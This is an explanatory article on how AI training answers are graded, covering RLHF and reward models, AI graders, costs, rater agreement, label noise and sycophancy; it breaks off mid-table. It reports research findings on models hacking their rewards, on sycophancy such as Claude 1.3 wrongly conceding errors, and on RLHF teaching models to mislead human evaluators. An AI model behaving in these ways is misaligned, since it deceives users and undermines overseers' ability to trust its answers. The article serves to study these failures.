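# Human oversight of AI training data, from human graders to AI graders

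## What is graded when a model is trained, and by whom?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it in stages, the first of which mainly requires a very large amount of text. The later stages also require judgments of the model's answers, such as which of two is better, whether a solution is correct, or whether a reply breaks a rule. Human oversight of AI training data means making these judgments, setting the standards for them, and checking the ones that machines make. People once made most of these judgments, but other language models now make many of them.

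A *grader* is any person or program that scores or ranks a model's answers for use in training or testing. A *label* is one recorded judgment of one item, such as "A is better than B" or "inaccurate".

### From predicting text to answering requests

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses unlabelled text. The training software gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then adjusts the model to make the token that came next in the passage more probable. This stage needs no grader because the text already contains the correct answer.

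Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions like it, since web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attributes this problem to the difference between the training objective, predicting the next token of a web page, and the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

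Developers deal with this in post-training, which is all the training after pretraining and the part that uses judgments. The simplest kind of judgment is a demonstration, in which a person reads a prompt (the text a user submits) and writes a good answer for the model to imitate. In a comparison, a grader reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or ranks them all. A score is a number for a single answer, and a pass/fail check records whether an answer meets some condition. For code, the check is often a unit test, a short program that runs the code on a known input and looks for the expected output. Verma (2026) says in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, that demonstrations teach form, preference training teaches taste, and checks by a program teach judgment. The last claim is a little overstated, since a unit test covers only what its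 author thought to test.

Comparison became the usual way to grade open-ended answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons. First, people can often recognise behaviour that they could not demonstrate. For example, hardly anyone could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it did one. Second, people found it much easier to judge consistently which of two things was better than to score each one consistently.

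### One prompt through RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number, called a reward, and the training algorithm makes behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program trained on human labels assigns the rewards.

One of the illustrative prompts in Ouyang et al. is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. A model already trained on demonstrations might write two stories in response. Story A is plain and complete. Story B is livelier but leaves the bear on the beach. If a human grader reads both and picks A, that choice is one label.

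Training needs scores for far more stories than anyone will read, so developers fit a *reward model* to a large collection of such choices. This is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Nobody tells the reward model what the number for story A ought to be. It has to find numbers that would explain the graders' choices, and the link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

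P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula above by assuming that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the formula. Much like these scores, chess ratings relate a difference in points to a probability of winning.

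Suppose the reward model currently gives story A a score of 1.5 and story B a score of 0.5. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a grader prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the grader's actual choice. The grader chose A, so the penalty is 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the grader had chosen B, the penalty would have been 1.31, and training would have moved the scores closer together, and by more. Over thousands of labels, training finds the scores that best predict the graders' choices.

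The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also puts every answer on a single scale, which can hide disagreement among graders. If half the graders prefer story B for its liveliness and half reject it for its missing ending, the best-fitting gap between the stories is about zero, as it would be if nobody could tell them apart. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

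The last step trains the *policy*, the model that will eventually answer users. It receives a fresh prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this purpose. They also subtracted a penalty from each score:

β × log( probability of the answer under the policy / probability under the demonstration-trained model )

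The constant β sets how much the penalty counts. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the model it started from to write a certain answer, that answer's score drops by about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy near the sort of text the reward model was trained on, because further away it can produce answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. No person reads the answers at this point, but the grader who preferred the complete bear story has influenced the scores of thousands of them.

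### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed this method on simulated robots and Atari games, with no language involved. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also declare a tie, or click "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. Each robot task used 700 labels and each Atari game 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task. For the backflip, the researchers gave 900 labels themselves in less than an hour. They do not report how many contractors took part.

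On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. One robot task, Ant, came out better with human labels than with artificial labels computed from the task's true reward, apparently because of the instructions graders received. The researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk. Labels therefore reflect the instructions given to graders as well as the graders' own judgment.

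They assumed a 10% chance that a grader answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. They also collected labels throughout training. When they collected all the labels at the start instead, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy pursued that part in strange ways. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless, identical rallies. The early labels covered only the clumsy play of an untrained system, so they gave little guidance once the policy had learned to return the ball.

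By 2022 OpenAI had moved the method to general requests in language, after earlier work on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text agreed with the researchers'. The training data fell into three sets:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
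|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompt |

The reward model learned from roughly ten times as many pairs of answers as prompts, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The demonstration figure overstates the number of distinct instructions, because the researchers made several training examples from some instructions by attaching different sets of worked examples to them.

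Contractors also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. The researchers used these ratings to compare finished models. They had earlier asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore correctly rank the same two answers differently in the two phases.

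The method worked well in the contractors' own judgment. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from, in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. This doesn't show that the preferences are universal, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

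A reward model also reproduces its graders' choices imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of graders in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of graders in the fifth group 69.6% of the time.

### Four kinds of grader

InstructGPT's training used two kinds of graders, people and a reward model. Current practice adds two more, and the differences among the four determine where human judgment enters training and how far its influence extends.

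People are the slowest and most expensive graders, and the other three kinds depend on them in some way. A person can consider things the instructions don't mention and report that a question makes no sense.

A reward model is trained on past labels to score new outputs. It takes very little compute to run, but it gives no reasons for its scores, so a developer who disagrees with one has no reasoning to check. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual source of the labels as human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

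That prompted language model is an *AI grader*, a general model that reads an answer along with written instructions and returns a verdict. The instructions are often a list of criteria, called a rubric. Some papers call the grader a judge or a verifier. Its standard comes from its instructions and from what it learned in its own training, whereas a reward model's standard comes from labelled examples. When AI graders supply the labels for the procedure described above, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

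The line between reward models and AI graders has blurred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preference labels, describes both a conventional reward model and a generative one, which writes a critique of an answer and then derives a score from it. The generative grader is a language model, but it is also trained on human labels. Its developers failed to train it from an ordinary chat model and had to start from a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

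The fourth kind is an ordinary program, such as a unit test or a script that compares a final number with a trusted reference answer. Training on these verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the Mellum 2 language model chose it over RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, so they didn't have to train a reward model whose errors might distort the training signal. This is a sound argument for that data, but the method excludes tasks that a program can't check, such as deciding whether the story about the bear is any good. People still choose the problems and write the tests, but they do so before training, and the program then applies those tests to every answer without further human review.

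### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

Researchers often call all of this *scalable oversight*, meaning the supervision of AI work that people cannot judge unaided. The term applies both when there are too many items for people to read and when an item is too hard for the person reading it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, that they prefer "amplified oversight" for the second difficulty because "scalable oversight" may also refer to spreading oversight across a large number of inputs.

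Christiano and colleagues had already run into both problems, the quantity of work to grade and the difficulty of grading it. In their main result, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model graded the rest. In one game, Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. If they were right, more labels of the same clips would have helped little.

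The two difficulties call for different remedies, and a remedy for the first can make the second worse. A reward model or an AI grader applies the same standard of judgment to more answers than people could read. Random labeling errors tend to cancel out over many labels, and the 10% allowance in the 2017 experiments corrected for such errors. Collecting more labels doesn't remove errors that graders share. If most graders accept a fluent false sentence as accurate because checking it would take half an hour, training the reward model on ten times as many labels makes it accept such sentences more reliably.

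## Why can human grading not keep up with the data?

Human graders couldn't keep up with the data even if they never made a mistake. A training run produces a very large number of answers, each answer takes time to judge, and few people know enough to judge the harder ones. The policy's answers also change as it trains, so labels from the start of a run describe answers that it no longer gives. Hiring more people helps with the number of answers, but it doesn't shorten the time an expert such as a doctor needs to read each one or bring old labels up to date.

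### A million answers in a day and a half

A fairly small experiment gives a sense of the numbers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer medical questions, in order to study how a policy learns to exploit its grader. An AI grader checked every answer against a rubric. The training set held 12,519 prompts, and the run went through it five times (five epochs). Each time, the policy wrote 16 answers to every prompt, because the training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt with one another. The total is

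12,519 × 5 × 16 = 1,001,520 answers.

The best available figure for the pace of human grading comes from Jain and colleagues, whose crowd workers checked single sentences for factual accuracy at an average of 25.2 ratings an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 39,700 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work, to rate each of the million answers once. But single ratings are often wrong, and Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Rating the million answers that many times would take one person about 218,600 hours, or 109 years.

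The actual run took about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). To match that speed, about 1,100 people would have to grade around the clock if each answer got one rating, or about 6,100 if each got 5.5. They also couldn't work at their own pace, because the algorithm needs the scores for one batch of answers before it can update the policy and produce the next. The run's last checkpoint came after 475 updates, so roughly 2,100 answers would arrive every four and a half minutes.

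These figures are rough because rating a medical answer is different from rating a sentence. A medical answer in this experiment could run to 2,000 tokens and make many separate claims, which suggests a slower pace. But the fact-checkers had to search the web for evidence, while a doctor can often tell at once whether an answer mentions a particular warning. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per prompt, so the run needed about 26 million verdicts. If every verdict took as long as a fact-check, the total would be about a million hours, though someone who had just read the answer would surely be faster. Even if the first estimate is ten times too high, this run, which covered a small model and a single subject, would still need 110 people grading day and night.

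Older projects needed far fewer graded answers. Contractors ranked fewer than 300,000 answers to train InstructGPT, a model for general use. The four main runs in the rubric experiment, two medical and two scientific, produced over five million answers.

### Hours for one item

Each judgment has taken longer as the tasks have become harder. Checking a sentence in the fact-checking study took about thirty times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took to compare two clips of a simulated robot. Professional work takes even longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, follows a writer who took a job with Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Several hundred people on her project wrote requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal, and each task took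 hours.

AI companies want such lists because no objective test can show whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. According to the feature, they have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work in their fields good.

A rubric can save a great deal of grading because it applies to every answer to its prompt, which in the medical run meant 80 answers. But the saving depends heavily on how long the rubric takes to write. If a professional needed three hours for each of the 12,519 prompts, the rubrics would take about 37,600 hours, almost as long as rating all the answers once. That work would be worthwhile only if the rubrics were used in several runs. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided it by taking their rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that its developers generated automatically.

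### The price and supply of experts

Pay varies widely with the grader's profession. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish survey of the market, puts average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour and pay for simple tasks at $12 to $25. The average on Mercor is $111, and the company advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Rates for some specialists are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer $400 for a civil rights attorney, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts labelling by oncologists at up to $500. Most of these figures come from advertisements or from Mercor itself, and some workers receive much less than advertised.

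Grading the medical run by hand would be too expensive for an experiment of its size. At Mercor's average rate, one rating per answer would cost $4.4 million, and 5.5 ratings per answer would cost $24 million. The run used about 576 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $6,000 at an assumed $10 per GPU-hour, excluding the AI grader.

AI developers still spend heavily on human data. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information described the financial document containing these figures, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised them in Chinese. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors, which was roughly $410 million over those six months. At $111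 an hour, that would pay for 3.7 million hours of work. If all of those hours had gone into rating answers 5.5 times each, they would have covered about 17 runs like the medical one.

Mercor is only one supplier, and the large developers could afford to spend more. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI alone plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. The supply of qualified people seems to be a tighter limit than money. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can deliver, even though its network includes more than 100,000 professionals, according to Dagens PS. Foody has an interest in saying so, but the pay rates also suggest a shortage. One doctor in the network said that the hourly pay matched his doctor's wage, which is presumably about what it takes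 to attract someone with a well-paid job. Developers could draw more doctors away from other work by paying more, but the total number of doctors can't grow quickly.

### Old labels, new answers

Even if a developer did collect a million expert labels before training began, many would lose their value during the run. In the bear story, if the untrained policy often leaves the bear on the beach, graders will prefer the complete stories, and the policy will soon learn to finish every one. The reward model then has to rank complete stories against each other, such as one with a moral tacked on and one without. Most of the early labels concern missing endings, so they help little with that ranking. Christiano and colleagues had the same trouble with Pong, where labels from the start of training didn't cover the later play.

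Developers can reduce the problem by continuing to label data during training. The textbook-style survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only preference data collected before training, from online RLHF, which collects more during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also describes a periodic version. It gathers 25,600 choices, trains a reward model and a policy on them, and uses the new policy to write the answers for the next 25,600. Shorter intervals give better results, but each update retrains both models from scratch, so the computing soon becomes burdensome.

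Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, offer some of the clearest evidence that old labels do harm. They trained a small model (the policy) to write short stories, using a reward model that they updated in rounds with critiques of the policy's latest stories. The critiques came from a stronger AI model playing the role of an expert. They then retrained the original policy against the reward model from each round. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the original policy's, but after the policy had trained for several hundred steps, the ones from later rounds agreed with the expert better. The reward models from the second and third rounds could bring the policy up to the level achieved by training directly on the expert's scores, but the one from the first round, which had been updated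 only with critiques of the original policy's stories, couldn't.

The later reward models were also trained on more critiques in total, so the age of the labels may not explain the whole difference. But if quantity had been the main reason, the later models would probably have done better on the early stories too, and they didn't.

Rubrics can go out of date in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which rubrics written before training missed habits that the policy picked up during it. A rubric that takes a professional three hours to write may therefore cover only older mistakes. The developer can't just collect human judgment in advance, and experts who grade during the run will delay it unless they keep pace.

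### How far can one label stretch?

The usual reply to this arithmetic is that people don't need to grade every answer, because a reward model can use each human label to help score many answers. In each round of Asghari and colleagues' online method, a grader compares two answers to each of 64 prompts. The policy writes 16 answers to each of those prompts and to each of 64 others, and the reward model scores all 2,048. That is 32 scored answers per human choice in one round, and each choice continues to shape the reward model afterwards.

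This is a good solution to the problem of volume, and RLHF has depended on it since 2017, but it assumes that the labels are still informative about the answers the policy now produces. Adding more labels may not help much. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a large increase in preference data brought only insignificant gains.

Their own aim was to make each label count for more. The method updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 choices, so the labels always concern recent answers. The reward model has a set of output layers in place of one, and the differences among their predictions indicate how uncertain it is. The algorithm uses that uncertainty to select the two answers that the grader compares. Earlier online methods had tended to collapse after a certain amount of training, and a small change to the policy's training signal prevented this. For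 an answer Y compared with an answer Y′, the signal is

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

where the reward model supplies the probability. Without the small positive constant ε, an answer with a probability of exactly one half would have no effect. With it, the algorithm slightly encourages such an answer.

On a model with nine billion parameters, this method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect that a million choices would match offline RLHF with a billion. They measured the tenfold gain but extrapolated the thousandfold gain from experiments with 200,000 training prompts, each of which received one choice. The extrapolation extends the offline results by a factor of 5,000.

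The experiment simulated all the human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The simulator drew its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning algorithm also assumes. Real graders get tired, change their standards and disagree with one another in ways the formula doesn't describe. The experiment also used the simulator to compare the finished models, so the results show how quickly the method learns the simulator's preferences. They are encouraging, but it would be unwise to use them to budget for human labels.

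*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) addresses the same problem by adding a bonus for the types of answers that past labels leave most uncertain, so that the policy doesn't abandon them too early. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier methods of this kind at two to five times.

### Training on a few thousand critiques

A choice between two answers conveys only which one the grader preferred. An expert who has spent half an hour on a story could also explain what is wrong with it. Ye and Benton tested whether such explanations allow training with far fewer expert judgments. They were interested in tasks where people can still judge a model's writing well, but can only judge a small share of it.

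They tried two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue their developers' intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert for that task. The expert critiqued each piece and scored it from 0 to 100. A copy of the small model was the everyday grader and supplied the rewards.

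Training then went in rounds. The policy trained against the small grader until the expert saw no further improvement in its stories or plans, or for a fixed number of steps. The expert then criticised a fresh sample, and the researchers used the critiques to correct the small grader before training resumed. They either changed the grader's instructions, for instance with a rubric drawn from the critiques, or trained it further (fine-tuning) to produce critiques and scores like the expert's.

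As a ceiling, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

| What the small grader received | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric drawn from critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
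| Fine-tuning on critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning clearly did best. The rubrics helped with stories but not with plans, where the small grader did at least as well with only the expert's original instructions. The written critiques mattered a great deal. When the researchers fine-tuned a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in their most successful version, the policy learned to exploit the grader within 200 steps in every round. Critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them, which is useful because people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to choose between a score of 62 and 65.

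If each critique took a person half an hour, 100,000 critiques would take 50,000 hours. A twentieth of them would take 2,500 hours and cost about $280,000 at $111 an hour. A large developer could easily afford this for an important task, but it would get only about 80% of the gain. Getting the full gain on stories would take roughly 17,000 hours and cost $1.9 million.

These savings may not carry over to human experts. The expert in Ye and Benton's study was an AI model applying one set of instructions, which is probably easier to imitate than a group of novelists, even though its scores for the same story varied by four or five points. Ye and Benton also tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Their evidence differs from Asghari and colleagues' on whether carefully choosing what the expert sees helps. Ye and Benton found that picking the stories on which the small grader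 was least certain, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking at random. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Ye and Benton were choosing a handful of examples for a grader's instructions, while Asghari and colleagues were choosing among answers throughout a long run. For checking how far an AI grader agrees with people, Unell and colleagues found that careful selection reduced the number of human labels by about a third.

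In the rubric method, Ye and Benton used most of the expert's judgments to choose between versions of the small grader and to check whether the policy had begun to exploit it. Writing a rubric took only ten examples, but comparing candidate rubrics for stories took 800 expert judgments, and each check on the policy took another 100.

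## How reliable are human graders?

Developers who buy expert labels usually check their reliability by giving the same items to two graders and counting how often the labels match. This count can mislead, because two people choosing labels at random would also match some of the time.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

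A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two graders compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each picks the first answer in half of the pairs, and they make the same choice in 80. By chance, both would pick the first answer in 25 pairs and the second answer in another 25, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

Now suppose the two graders check 100 sentences for accuracy. Each marks 90 as accurate, and 80 of their labels match again. Chance agreement is now 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is about −0.11. All 80 matches are sentences that both graders marked as accurate. Each grader also flagged ten sentences as inaccurate, but the other marked all ten as accurate.

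Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond chance, not whether they are right. Two graders can agree because they share a misconception or secretly consult the same chatbot. But if every item has a correct answer and two equally good graders make their mistakes independently, 80% agreement on items split evenly between two labels means each grader is right about 89% of the time.

Agreement on real preference data is much lower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least 10,000 pairs of answers and several graders per pair. A version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Graders disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the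 researchers left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

Much of this disagreement has causes other than error. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and found that the most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, graders had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. In other cases, the prompt allowed two reasonable readings. Mistakes in the answers, which some graders had missed or thought unimportant, played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. These shares are rough because they come from 50 pairs per dataset and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas just under 0.6.

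### What a majority vote removes

Developers often collect several labels per item and keep the majority's choice, which works well when graders make mistakes independently. If each grader is right 80% of the time, the majority vote of three graders is right 90% of the time, and that of five is right 94% of the time.

The same arithmetic works against the developer when most graders make the same mistake. If a false sentence is plausible enough that each grader has only a 40% chance of catching it, a majority of five will catch it 32% of the time, less often than a single grader would.

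On a matter of taste, a majority vote hides disagreement. If 60% of users want the short necklace answer and 40% want the long one, a panel of 101 graders will choose the short one about 98% of the time, and the recorded label will make the preference look settled. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models learn this false certainty. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores from 1 to 5, scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when graders clearly agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when graders had strong preferences in opposite directions. The gap was only 0.86 points when most graders called the pair a tie. Training on each grader's label separately didn't solve the problem in the standard reward models they tested.

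### Would graders notice if someone swapped their choices?

Agreement between graders is also weak evidence of how firmly each grader holds a view. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method from psychology. In the original experiments on "choice blindness", people chose between two faces, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps.

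Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each of them read 20 short conversations from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, and picked the better of two answers. In four of the 20 cases, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked them to justify choosing it. The page left out the other answer and the A and B labels.

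The participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why people associate Lucifer with the morning star. The next page showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Graders are probably more stable than the figure of 91% unnoticed makes them look. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so that person either remembered the choice or hadn't read the new page closely. Another 71 justifications were too vague to assign to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Only 42, or 21%, gave reasons drawn from the swapped answer. Ordinary labelling software would also have saved the original click, so the swap wouldn't have put a wrong label into the data. The participants' choices matched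 the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more worrying. With the answers in random order, that is a kappa of about 0.12.

Wu then simulated bad labels by randomly flipping a share of the 160,800 HH-RLHF training labels and training reward models on the result. A small reward model with 86 million parameters lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on untouched test pairs with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. With half flipped, it lost 17.4 points and did no better than chance.

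The Bradley–Terry formula explains why accuracy holds up so well. Suppose 80% of graders would prefer story A to story B. After 30% of the labels are flipped, 62% of the labels still favour A (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The reward model still ranks A first, but the best-fitting gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, which a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly notice. In Wu's experiment, it took about 16% wrong labels to halve the average gap in the small reward model, and about 33% in one with two billion parameters.

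Random flips do less damage than flips on close pairs. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small reward model reversed 40% of the rankings given by one trained on clean labels, compared with 20% for random flips at the same rate. A tired or indifferent grader presumably slips most often on close pairs. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, as one would expect, but their reward-model scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

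### Can working conditions push graders the same way?

Wu's flipped labels had no consistent direction, but graders' errors may sometimes have one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that graders under sustained stress, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Graders who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material might all shift this way.

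In their model, if a fraction f of labels come from graders in such a state, and the state raises the chance of preferring a comforting answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47 in favor of the comforting answer, and the score gap grows from zero to 0.12. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the policy's odds of writing the comforting answer rather than the other grow by a factor of exp(0.12/β), where β is the constant that keeps the policy near its starting point. If β were 0.1, that factor would be about 3.3.

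More labels wouldn't remove the shift, just as they don't remove any other error that graders share, and the shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 graders work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent graders.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence of the effect in preference data, and most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation, which is a different job. They suggest that a company with timestamps and grader IDs could check whether preferences drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If labels stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis would be weaker. Outsiders could compare released models,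 where the effect should appear mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral questions. The most direct test is whether graders' preference for validation grows with exposure, but only the companies hold the records it requires.

### Approval and sycophancy

Graders can reward an agreeable answer even when they aren't under stress. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

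Sharma and colleagues tested whether human labels encouraged this. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict the graders' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Graders also tended to prefer truthful answers.

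Researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared sycophantic answers, which endorsed the misconception, with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

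Approval can also reward an answer for looking correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks with known right answers. One task was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument or ten to judge each program, and earned bonuses for judging correctly. The table shows what changed after RLHF. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

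| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from untimed human judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

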